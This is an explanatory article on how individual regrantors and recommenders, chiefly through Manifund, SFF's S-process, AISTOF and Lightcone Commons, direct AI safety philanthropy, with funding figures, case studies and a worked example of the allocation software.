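# How individual regrantors and recommenders shape which AI safety projects exist

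## What are regrantors and recommenders, and how much AI safety money do they direct?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Philanthropists pay for a large part of it, mostly through foundations whose staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants. Some donors instead give a budget to a regrantor, a person who works in the field and chooses which projects to fund. Others ask several recommenders, who also work in the field, for separate lists of projects to fund, then decide how far to follow each list.

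A grant from October 2023 shows regranting on a very small scale. In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, the philosopher Robert Long proposed to spend five weeks studying whether AI systems could be conscious. The proposal appeared on Manifund, a website where anyone can read applications and donors' reasons for funding them. Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, estimated that press requests and applications for jobs and funding were taking up about 20 hours of Long's week, or 100 hours over five weeks. Becker rounded up to 120, multiplied by $60 an hour and gave $7,200 from a budget that other people had entrusted to him. No panel scored the proposal. Becker disclosed that he and Long had been housemates for a couple of months.

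### Who can say yes, and whose money it is

A regrantor spends someone else's money and can approve a grant alone, usually subject to a light check. Manifund (2025) gives its regrantors budgets of $100,000 or more and expects most grants to fall between $5,000 and $50,000. A recommender ranks or values applications for a donor, who decides what to fund. In committee grantmaking, several reviewers score or vote on applications and make a joint decision, so a reviewer who loves a project has to persuade the others.

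Twelve recommenders advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. They discussed applications with one another but did not have to agree. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each recommender stated separately what funding each applicant was worth, and software turned those statements into grants, a method called the S-process. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, set how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final sums.

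Some arrangements don't fit these definitions neatly. SFF also has around 40 "Speculators" who are effectively regrantors, since each has roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a fast grant alone before the full round. Since 2026 Manifund has also taken on self-funded regrantors. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, they bring at least $50,000 of their own and leave the contracts and payments to Manifund. They approve grants alone, but nobody has delegated money to them, so it is probably clearer to think of them as ordinary donors with administrative help.

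SFF began in 2019 with Tallinn's money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave budgets to a large group of regrantors. The fund ended when the exchange collapsed that November. Manifund started regranting in 2023, the same year that Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, ran a round called Lightspeed Grants. The round had a $5 million budget and about five recommenders, and Tallinn was the main donor. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, announced a successor to Lightspeed Grants, called Lightcone Commons, in July 2026.

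### The main funders

The best public source on how much AI safety money regrantors and recommenders direct is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives what, last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is one of the funders listed, and many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has 119 staff working on grants, 43 of them on AI teams, and they mostly find grantees through their own research. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by making recommendations to them. It is a recommender in a loose sense, but its donors receive advice from an institution rather than separate lists from individuals, so it belongs with the staffed foundations.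 So does BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026. Its grants are much smaller, averaging about $7,000 each. By November it had made 1,276 of them, worth $9.15 million in total.

SFF and Lightcone Commons both rely on recommenders, who work part-time at SFF. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has taken part in four SFF rounds, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the job nominally takes 30 hours and that the panel received more than 200 applications in the 2026 round. The panel recommended $63.13 million in that round, an average of about $5 million for each of its twelve recommenders. Lightcone Commons opens a similar process to many donors at once. Habryka explains in the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, that each donor picks which recommenders to follow, or funds projects directly, and that no donor or recommender can block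 another donor's grant. Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grantees from its first round by 1 November.

Manifund is the main platform for regranting in the strict sense. Its rules require grants to be published with the regrantor's name, the amount and the reasons. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is closest to a regrantor with a very large budget. It pools money from several donors, and JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, runs it largely alone. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants committed. Zhang is also one of SFF's Speculators, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, so the programmes are not fully separate.

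For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the place where unknown applicants could ask for small grants. It started in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The team that ran it was closest to a committee, but most of its members were practitioners who spent the bulk of their time on research, policy or running organisations rather than on grants. EA Funds, the programme that housed the fund, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. In the spring of 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month, and Open Philanthropy had provided some 45% of its funding the year before (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). By 2025 its recorded grants had fallen to 20, worth $1.2 million.

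The LTFF closed in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF* that its managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. The grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work near policy, also caused the Centre legal difficulties out of proportion to their size. About three-quarters of the remaining $3.7 million stays under the old managers' oversight, mainly for Lightcone Commons' first round. The rest seeds a new Transformative AI Fund, led full-time by Lowe Lundin. Parikh did not pass on the old name because the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and the new team had yet to earn its own. Similarly, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, relied on the LTFF after evaluating it in 2023 but does not yet recommend the new fund, which it has not evaluated (*Effective Altruism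 Funds*).

| Funder | Who judges | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation staff | $409M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Staff who advise donors | $60M | $200M |
| SFF | Recommenders and Speculators | $35M | $64M |
| AISTOF | One fund manager | about $15M | $40M |
| Manifund | Regrantors and other donors | $6M | $8M |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | Part-time managers, then full-time staff | $1.2M | $4M |
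| BlueDot Impact | Staff | about $0 | $11M |
| Lightcone Commons | Recommenders | $0 | $45M |
| Five other foundations | Mostly staff | $40M | $480M |
| Total | | about $566M | about $1.85B |

The five other foundations are the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic, Astralis, Schmidt Sciences and the GTR AI Safety Fund. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of what they expect to give in 2026.

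### About a tenth of the money

SFF, AISTOF and Manifund together gave about $56 million in 2025, so individuals and recommenders directed roughly a tenth of the listed total of about $566 million. For 2026, the same three plus Lightcone Commons come to $157 million out of $1.85 billion, or between 8% and 9%. The amount nearly triples, but its share falls slightly because giving by staffed foundations is growing even faster.

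These percentages are rough and could be too high or too low. The $409 million for Coefficient is the total of two whole funds, but Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Using the lower figure raises the share to 11%. The SFF and Manifund totals, however, include money that should not be counted. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI portion of SFF's money at about 86%. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that regrantors spent about $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026, and the rest of Manifund's $6 million came from other users of the site. Correcting for both lowers the share to a little over 8%. The AISTOF figure is the least certain, because AISTOF publishes no annual accounts and the $15 million is an estimate based mostly on a lump sum, with few itemised grants behind it. Without AISTOF, the share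 is about 7%.

Some money is also counted twice. The $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund in 2025 appears in both funders' rows. The LTFF's leftover balance appears in its own row for 2026, and most of it will appear again under Lightcone Commons. The total covers only the philanthropic funders in the Bulletin's main table, so it excludes government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

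Most of the tenth also comes through recommenders. Regrantors in the strict sense, who have a Manifund budget and can approve grants alone, account for about a third of one per cent of the 2025 total. SFF's Speculators can also approve grants alone, and $6.15 million of the funding SFF recommended in 2025 had already reached recipients through their grants. Still, SFF makes up most of the tenth, and a donor has the final say there.

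The source of a grant's money is becoming a less reliable guide to who evaluated the project. Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, became SFF's second donor in 2026 and covers $29.03 million of its main round, while Tallinn covers $34.10 million. Moskovitz has also put money into Lightcone Commons. He now pays both foundation staff and part-time recommenders to evaluate overlapping sets of projects.

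### Why a small share can still matter

The share is much larger than a tenth when measured by the number of funding decisions. In 2025, SFF made 88 grants and 144 projects received money through Manifund, for a total of 232. Coefficient's two funds also list 232 grants for that year. The exact match is a coincidence, and some of the Manifund projects had no regrantor backing them, but the comparison gives a fair idea of the difference in scale. Coefficient's average grant was about $1.8 million and SFF's was about $390,000, while the average regrant in Manifund's 2025 cycle was about $14,000.

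Sums that small are often the first money a project gets. EA Funds, which was raising money for such grants at the time, argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all, and that many institutions don't make grants of that size. The second claim, at least, is easy to believe, because Longview rarely considers anything under $200,000, according to Manifund. Several Manifund regrantors backed the research group Timaeus in 2023. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* that this was the group's first research funding and let it start months earlier than it otherwise would have.

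Larger funders may then follow, though it is hard to tell how much the early grant influenced them. Gavin Leech (2024), in *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of every live project in the field. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and Manifund regrantor, paid for the $8,000 version. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, mentioned the project in a forum post. Staff at Open Philanthropy read the post, and Open Philanthropy then granted $5,000 (*Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*). Manifund presents this as a regrant that drew in a big funder, but Matt Putz, who worked at Open Philanthropy, pointed out at the time that the project would have qualified for an open call his organisation was already running. Manifund clearly supplied speed and publicity, but Leech might well have got the money through that call anyway, only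 later and with more paperwork.

It is also unclear whether Long needed the $7,200 grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) counts it among the programme's best, because Long went on to found Eleos AI, an organisation that studies AI welfare and has since raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". But when Becker made the grant, the first reservation he listed was that Long did not really need the funding.

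Regrantors also run out of money quickly. In April 2026 Becker granted $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia. He had already given the people behind it $73,000 in two grants, which paid for a study of how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. By April Lyptus had drafted six-month budgets of $300,000 and $600,000, and Becker thought the group could use more than he had given. The last $50,000 had used up his Manifund budget, so he wrote to other funders on its behalf.

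## How does one regrantor's opinion become a funded project?

A regrant on Manifund starts when a donor who would rather not choose projects gives money to Manifund's charity. The donor either lets the staff divide it among regrantors or names the regrantors who should get it. When the programme launched in 2023, Manifund gave 14 regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each, mostly from one anonymous donor's $1.5 million. Donors can't veto the regrantors' grants, because Manifund thinks the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better.

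### From a budget to a bank account

The regrantor then has to find something to fund, which was the slow part at first. A few weeks after handing out the first budgets, Manifund's team wrote that regrantors were spending more slowly than expected. Anyone can post a project on the site and wait for a regrantor to notice it. Neuronpedia, which makes software for examining the inner workings of AI models, began that way with a request for $2,500. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't asked for money. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a look back at his 2023 grants, Becker guessed that regrantors had found most of the projects they funded outside the site.

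Once regrantors have chosen a project, they decide how much to give and publish their reasons, as Becker did for Long. Becker wrote that his own charitable donations had been something of a hobby, but that writing for an audience made him question his reasoning because he might look stupid in front of colleagues. He planned to stop his recurring donations and give less often, with more thought.

Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and that the project is genuine and fits the charity's mission. Manifund can refuse a grant for any reason but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. After approval, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, ready to withdraw. Manifund can get an urgent grant from recommendation to bank account in under a week (Manifund, 2025).

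Regrantors who spend their budgets well may get more. Manifund offers top-ups to those who are "making exciting grants", and donors can add to the budget of anyone they trust. Manifund's *Joel Becker* lists the transactions of one regrantor whose budget grew. Becker had $50,000 to give in 2023. He started 2025 with $100,000, then received two deposits of $50,000, and had spent practically all of it by the end of January 2026. Another $150,000 arrived that spring and went to Lyptus Research. In all, he gave about $350,000 in the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026. Neel Nanda gave about $450,000, so two of the 13 regrantors directed roughly 40% of the cycle's $2 million.

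The transaction records don't explain the top-ups, but the timing suggests that regrantors receive them mostly for grants that look promising, rather than for results. Becker received his first two before the end of 2025, when few of the projects he had backed that year could have produced much, so Manifund and its donors were presumably judging how good his choices looked.

According to Manifund's dashboard, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million to 201 projects between the programme's launch and July 2026. The average grant was about $15,000, but the average project received about $25,000 because regrantors often back the same project. About half of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle were for $5,000 or less, including $600 towards presenting a poster in Tokyo, while the largest was $200,000.

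### What regrantors look for

Manifund advises regrantors to make grants that are local, small and fast. A local grant goes to someone the regrantor knows about but the big funders don't. Manifund wants regrantors with "taste, dealflow, and hustle". Taste means recognising good people and ideas early. Dealflow, a term from venture capital, means the supply of promising projects that reaches a person. Regrantors also need time for the work, ideally at least five hours a month to meet people, write up grants and follow up afterwards. Manifund mostly prefers people who can't easily get a project funded some other way, since giving a budget to someone a foundation already listens to changes less.

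Becker's first year doesn't fit well with the idea that regrantors find projects through their networks. He had expected his unusually large circle of contacts to give him an advantage. Yet only one of his eight grants came from asking those contacts for recommendations, and the person who made that recommendation had already funded the same recipient. The grant to Long came from something Becker knew privately and would have known anyway. He suggested several reasons. Ideas come up when people meet, and he had spent much of 2023 on his own. Contacts who might have suggested that a certain person start a certain organisation knew that a share of $50,000 wouldn't pay for it. Most people also don't habitually look for things that nobody has funded yet.

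Instead, he looked for projects that other funders might miss because they were too small, too politically awkward for those funders, or run by people who didn't realise they could ask for money. He passed on some projects he liked because other funders could judge them more easily. Grantmakers with more expertise later funded all of these, which suggests he was right to save his money.

Nanda gave similar reasons for granting $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*. He thought existing funders had overlooked it, so he wasn't worried about adverse selection, the risk that a project still needs money because better-informed funders have refused it. This is hard to judge from outside, because a project lacks money whether funders overlooked it or rejected it. Becker funded two of his eight projects despite believing that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on them.

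A regrantor can also end up funding work outside their original plans. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted to fund individuals studying whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims. In December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, and acknowledged that it wasn't the kind of grant he had meant to make.

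Becker doubted that regranting would scale well within one person's budget. Someone who hears about only a few projects will fund the best of them first, so the early grants look unusually strong and the later ones are likely to disappoint. Manifund makes nearly the same argument when it tells donors that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. That is a good reason to recruit more regrantors, but it counts against large top-ups for those who have already spent their first $100,000. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026, which needed $5 million, would have done both, starting 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

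### How a regrantor changes what gets done

Regrantors can ask someone to start a project or apply for money. They can pay before anyone else does, give a project credibility with other donors, or keep it running between larger grants. A single grant often does several of these, which makes it hard to tell which mattered.

Becker encouraged Long to seek funding and made the first grant himself. Early in 2023, Long had ideas for experiments on AI consciousness that he could only run with access to the most advanced models. He had good contacts at the companies that built them but was still unsure whether to ask for a desk and some access. Becker found this preposterous. He thought Long should consider starting a research group, and nudged him towards this for months. Becker later counted Long among three people who had asked for funding only because of him.

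The money then bought time for work that was partly under way. Long was already writing a paper with Ethan Perez, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, and Becker estimated he could redirect a bit less than half of Long's working hours. Long reported in Manifund's *Robert Long* that he had finished the paper, on what AI systems' statements about themselves might reveal about their moral status, and that it had grown into a small research programme. Other donors brought the total to $12,020. Long withdrew $10,000 and left the rest in his account. This fits Becker's suspicion that Long didn't strictly need funding, and the months of nudging may well have mattered more than the $7,200.

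The clearest case of several regrantors funding the same project is Forethought, a non-profit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Nanda asked it to apply and gave $200,000 in February 2026. Four other regrantors added $165,000 the same month: Perez gave $100,000, Alexandra Bates $50,000, Lauren Mangla $10,000 and Ryan Kidd $5,000. No other project received as much from regrantors in that cycle.

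Nanda's invitation brought Forethought to the others' attention, but it's less clear that his endorsement persuaded them. Perez wrote that Forethought's work had opened up new areas in his own research, and Bates that the organisation seemed somewhat short of money. There are no reasons on Manifund's dashboard for the two smallest grants. Forethought was also already known to funders. It reported in its application that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months and that both Longview and Coefficient Giving had recommended it to donors. Under Manifund's guidance, an organisation that has raised more than $1 million should already be known to the big funders. Forethought would have existed without the $365,000, but the money probably affected how fast it grew, because Forethought planned to hire at least three researchers and possibly more if the money allowed.

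Endorsement probably does more for small projects that nobody has vetted. Funders often wait for one another to go first, and Becker sometimes made a small grant mainly to show that somebody was seriously interested. He was the first donor to nearly all of his eight projects, and most of them later received significant funding from others. His grants may have attracted that money, or he may just have been quick to spot projects that others would like. On four of the eight, other regrantors wrote that they agreed with his reasoning or deferred to it. Deferring gets a project funded faster, but a project with five donors may then have been independently judged by only one or two of them.

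By the spring of 2026, Lyptus Research had overspent, and its founder, Sean Peters, had used some of his own savings. Lyptus asked for $100,000 to keep three people working for two months while it registered as a charity and prepared applications for larger grants. Of that, $20,000 was back pay.

Becker agreed to the full amount and told Peters that he was asking for too little. He didn't want the team to spend time raising money in small rounds, so he suggested starting the conversation at $500,000, though he wasn't yet ready to back that figure himself. Peters, who had meant to scope the larger applications carefully, drafted two bigger budgets almost at once. Becker also urged him to build much harder tasks for the group's study of cyberattacks, because he expected the newest AI models to solve all the existing ones. After talking to Nate Rush, a colleague at the AI testing organisation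 METR, Becker softened this advice and left the choice of focus to Lyptus.

By then Becker had funded every stage of the group's short history. The first of his two earlier grants paid for Peters to move from software engineering into AI safety, and the second paid for the cyberattack study. Austin Chen approved the bridge grant, commenting that regranting "shines" in fast, expert-led grantmaking like this. Becker could decide quickly because he knew the work so well, but that was also why Lyptus had no second funder when his budget ran out.

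### Who bears the loss if nobody else agrees

If a Manifund regrant produces nothing useful and no other funder steps in, the donor who funded the regrantor's budget loses the money. The recipient doesn't have to repay it, and no later round reimburses anyone. The regrantor loses some reputation and perhaps the chance of a top-up.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains that each Speculation Grant is an advance on whatever the organisation is awarded in the next full round. The organisation then receives only the amount, if any, by which the award exceeds the grant. If a Speculator gives $50,000 and the round's recommenders later settle on $200,000, the organisation gets another $150,000. If they settle on $30,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. The programme has grown from about 20 volunteers sharing some $4 million in 2022 to about 40 Speculators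 with around $20 million between them.

In that second case, Jaan Tallinn loses the extra $20,000, since he was funding all the Speculation Grants when SFF last updated its rules in February 2025. Speculators don't risk their own money, but their budgets shrink if the recommenders think poorly of their choices. A poor evaluation can also hurt the organisation's reputation.

Speculators also decide which projects the recommenders get to see. An applicant is guaranteed a place in the full round only after receiving a Speculation Grant. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. That figure excludes applications that were never evaluated, so it doesn't show how many applicants the Speculators turn away. Recommenders can add an application themselves, but they rarely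 do, so a project that interests none of the 40 Speculators will usually never reach them. One interested Speculator is enough to let a project through, which should favour unusual ideas. Early grants listed in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* include $20,000 for a cave exploration society and $30,000 for a children's maths circle.

Speed is the other reason for the grants. A full round takes six to eight months, whereas a Speculator can approve an application within a week or so. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Applicants must still complete the full application, because the recommenders will evaluate the project afterwards.

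*Lightcone Commons* offers funding before the main round, as SFF's Speculation Grants do, but applicants don't need this early funding to enter the round. When a reader pointed out that SFF's recommenders could let in applications without a Speculation Grant, Oliver Habryka replied that he still wouldn't tell an applicant the grants were meaningfully optional. On his platform, any funder can give a trusted person a budget for "direct grants", which go out before the quarterly round. The funder can review each grant personally, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out at once.

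Suppose a direct grantor gives a project $10,000. In the next round, the first $10,000 that donors allocate to the project goes back into the grantor's budget, so those donors take over the cost. If they allocate nothing, the funder who set up the budget bears the full cost. Habryka encourages funders to refund part of the budget when a project only just missed out. At SFF, Tallinn paid for the advances and was also the main donor in the rounds that followed, but on Lightcone Commons the cost can pass from one donor to another. The refund gives direct grantors a reason to choose projects that the round's recommenders will like, because they can then spend the same money again. Habryka kept direct grants limited in the first round, but he eventually wants most successful applicants to receive at least some money within a week or two of applying.

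AISTOF has no later round to repay it, so its pooled donors bear the losses. In a draft note since marked as out of date, Manifold Markets (2025) described a fund with no application form, whose donors each give between $100,000 and $10 million a year to charity. JueYan Zhang approached people, or they approached him. One grant went to a university researcher who had been offered a short contract at the UK AI Safety Institute, which couldn't sponsor the necessary visa. Zhang heard about the researcher from someone whose earlier referrals had been good, checked two references, had a conversation and recommended the grant.

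His grants are larger than most regrants. AISTOF has given $4.6 million to 46 projects through Manifund, an average of about $100,000 each. The fund may also get some of its money back. According to Manifund, Zhang has arranged investments of $400,000 and $350,000 in two companies and a $400,000 loan to a third organisation, Ink & Switch. Manifund usually returns any proceeds to the account that made the investment.

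Microgrants keep the possible loss small. BlueDot Impact's staff awarded its first 77 rapid grants, which averaged about $650 and mostly paid for computing, according to *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*. The AI researcher Leo Gao gives $10,000 at a time and decides alone. According to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, he messaged Chen for help with the logistics, sent over a document and launched the programme the same day. He wants strange, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over, and says he is tired of the way academics write grant applications. By July 2026 he had made ten grants, mostly for technical safety work. Manifund used his programme to try out self-funded regranting, so at least part of the $100,000 he has granted is his own money.

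## How does the S-process turn several people's judgments into grants?

An SFF recommender draws a curve showing what each extra dollar to a project would be worth, rather than recommending a fixed amount. Software then combines all the recommenders' curves to set the size of the grant. The S stands for "simulation". Before any money is given out, the donor and the recommenders can try different budgets and ways of dividing the donor's trust among the recommenders, and see which projects would gain or lose.

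### From curves to grants

SFF calls the curve a marginal value function. It shows how valuable the next dollar would be to an applicant, given what the applicant has already received. A small charity might need its first $50,000 to stay open but spend its fifth $50,000 on a nicer office, so the software doesn't let a curve rise as the grant grows. Recommenders can draw most curves by entering the value of the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, then bending the line between those two points.

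The units are arbitrary, so a recommender who doubled every number would get the same result. The software uses the numbers only to work out which applicant that recommender would fund next. Exaggerating helps only if the recommender does it for some applicants and not others.

The donor draws the same kind of curve for each recommender. It shows how much the donor values letting that person direct the next dollar, given how much they have already directed. A donor who trusts someone's best few ideas but not the rest can start the curve high and make it fall steeply.

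The software then hands out the budget in small steps. At each step, it assigns some of the donor's money to the recommender the donor currently rates highest, then to the applicant that recommender values most. It moves along both curves by the amount spent and repeats until the money runs out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes this as recommenders taking turns.

An applicant's place on every curve depends on the total it has received, whoever directed the money. Without that rule, popular projects would get too much. *Musing about preference allocation* (Carlson, 2023) gives a simple example. Two judges agree that the first $50 should go to one charity and the next $50 to another. A donor with $100 trusts them equally. If each judge spends $50 on their first choice, the first charity gets $100 and the second gets nothing, although neither judge wanted the first to get more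 than $50.

The first results are a draft. Recommenders read one another's notes, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and redraw their curves until the end of the last meeting. Over the same period, the donor revises the curves that represent how much they trust each recommender, then makes final adjustments to the grants. The process doesn't bind the donor. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the S-process later recommended $223,000.

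### A small round with numbers

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. The applicants are a research lab, a training course and an independent theorist. Ana thinks the theorist's work is worthless, but Ben thinks it is the best of the three. To keep the arithmetic simple, the curves fall in steps and the software allocates $50,000 at a time. The table shows the value of each dollar within each successive $50,000.

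| | 1st $50,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: lab | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ana: course | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ana: theorist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: lab | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben: course | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben: theorist | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The donor trusts Ana and Ben equally, so they get three turns each. Ana gives her first $50,000 to the lab, and Ben gives his to the theorist. Both do the same on their second turns. On her last turn, Ana still rates the lab (8) above the course (6), so she gives to the lab again. Ben has already given the theorist as much as he thinks is useful, so he gives his last $50,000 to the course. The lab ends up with $150,000, the theorist with $100,000 and the course with $50,000. The result would be the same if Ben went first.

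Now suppose the director tells Ana that the lab can hire only one person this year, and she decides that each dollar beyond $100,000 is worth 1. She spends her last turn on the course instead. Ben also spends his last turn there, because he values the course's second $50,000 at 5 and the lab's third $50,000 at 3. The course gains $50,000, the lab loses $50,000, and nothing changes for the theorist.

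If the donor trusts Ben less after watching him argue with Ana, the donor might give Ana four turns and Ben two. With the original curves, Ben would spend both of his turns on the theorist, whose work only he likes. Ana would spend all four of hers on the lab, because she values its last $50,000 at 7 and the course's first $50,000 at 6. The course would get nothing, even though both recommenders rate it second.

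After its 2025 round, SFF ran this kind of experiment on real curves, simulating how another $5 million or another $15 million would have been distributed. It published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR would have received $220,000 of the extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of the extra $15 million. The forecasting organisation Metaculus would have received $90,000 in the smaller simulation and only $100,000 in the larger one. The recommenders probably thought that Metaculus had nearly enough money already and that METR could use a lot more. The larger simulation involved some guesswork because Tallinn's own curves covered only the first $5 million. SFF divided the other $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to how much he had trusted them so far.

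### What averaging would do

A committee that averaged Ana's and Ben's numbers would give the lab $200,000 and the course $100,000. The theorist, Ben's favourite, would get nothing, because the theorist's first $50,000 averages 4, just below the 4.5 for the lab's last $50,000.

| | Lab | Course | Theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original curves, equal trust | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Ana thinks the lab needs only $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
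| The donor trusts Ben less | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Averaged scores | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it designed the S-process to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns that the grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

A sceptic therefore has very little power. Ana can refuse to spend her own share on the theorist, but she can't stop Ben from spending his. She can only try to change Ben's mind, or the donor's mind about Ben. SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a grant, which it then marks with an asterisk. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though the grant had two asterisks, meaning that at least two recommenders had disowned it.

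Something similar happens when judges disagree only about amounts. Carlson imagines a donor dividing $100 between two charities with advice from two judges. The judge the donor trusts more would give them $25 and $75, and the other would give them $30 and $70. If the money goes out in stages, the final split can still be $30 and $70, because the less trusted judge keeps adding money to the first charity after the other judge thinks it has enough. Carlson found this weird at first, then concluded that such a method strongly favors funding every judge's top priorities. That suits a donor who worries more about missing good projects than about funding bad ones.

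Projects like the course, which everyone quite likes but nobody puts first, do worse under this system. SFF partly makes up for this with a Synthetic Mean Recommender, an imaginary extra member of the panel. Its curves are the average of everyone else's, weighted to give each real recommender equal influence. If Ana and Ben's donor assigned all $300,000 to this imaginary recommender, the grants would be those in the last row of the table.

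In practice it directed much less in 2025, about a tenth ($3.58 million) of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. Some organisations depended on it heavily, though. FAR AI, a research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. Many others got nothing from it, which could mean that the average recommender disliked them or that other recommenders had already given them as much as the averaged curve justified.

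### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to request part of their funding as a matching pledge, which the donor pays only if the applicant raises money elsewhere. Applicants choose a matching rate between 0.25x and 4x. At 2x, the donor pays $2 for every $1 of outside donations. Applicants also set a deadline, a fundraising target and the amount they would like as an ordinary grant before any matching starts.

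The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes an imaginary Beta Institute that wants $35,000 as an ordinary grant and hopes to raise $50,000 from others with a 2x match, so its matching pledge can't exceed $100,000. If the S-process recommends $20,000, all of it is an ordinary grant. If it recommends $100,000, the institute gets a $35,000 ordinary grant and a $65,000 pledge. If it recommends $250,000, the pledge reaches its $100,000 limit and the other $150,000 is an ordinary grant.

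Applicants who ask for a pledge also get a better chance of funding. The software first runs the round without matching and calculates how much the recommenders value each applicant's grant. It then estimates how much they would value that grant plus the outside money the pledge should bring in, allowing for the chance that the applicant won't claim the full pledge. Dividing the second value by the first gives a "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies every recommender's curve for that applicant by this number and runs the round again.

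Suppose the course in Ana and Ben's round asks for its $50,000 as a 2x pledge, and SFF is confident that the course can raise the $25,000 it needs from outside. Without matching, the grant is worth 300,000 units ($50,000 at 6 per dollar). The outside money adds 125,000 ($25,000 at 5 per dollar). The multiplier is 425,000 divided by 300,000, or about 1.42. This raises the value of the course's second $50,000 from 5 per dollar to about 7.1, slightly more than the 7 that Ben assigns to the theorist's second $50,000. When the software runs the round again with both recommenders' judgments unchanged, the course gets $100,000 and the theorist drops to $50,000.

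This makes sense if the pledge brings in new money. But SFF's rules let applicants count donations promised before the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards, as well as gifts from donors who have never heard of the pledge. Some of the matched money would therefore have come anyway, and unless the software discounts for this, the multiplier gives applicants too much credit. SFF does exclude money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own donors.

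Pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, more than a quarter of the total. Applicants who choose a lower matching rate get a bigger boost, but they must raise more from other donors for each pledged dollar they collect. FAR AI chose 0.25x for a pledge of $719,000, so it needed almost $2.9 million from other donors to collect all of it.

### Ordered lists at Lightcone Commons

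In Lightcone Commons, recommenders write an ordered list instead of drawing curves. A recommender might put Project Alpha first, to receive money until another dollar there is only as good as a dollar to Project Beta. Both projects would then receive money until another dollar to either is only as good as a dollar to Project Gamma. Donors write the same kind of list, which can include recommenders as well as projects.

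This changes little when recommenders simply take turns, because the software then uses their curves only to find out what each would fund next, and a list provides that directly. Ana's curves put the lab's first $200,000 ahead of any money for the course. With equal budgets, a list in that order would produce the same grants as in the first version of the round above. The actual numbers matter for averaging and for the leverage multiplier. Habryka has dropped the special treatment of matching pledges and tells recommenders to weigh them like any other evidence about an application.

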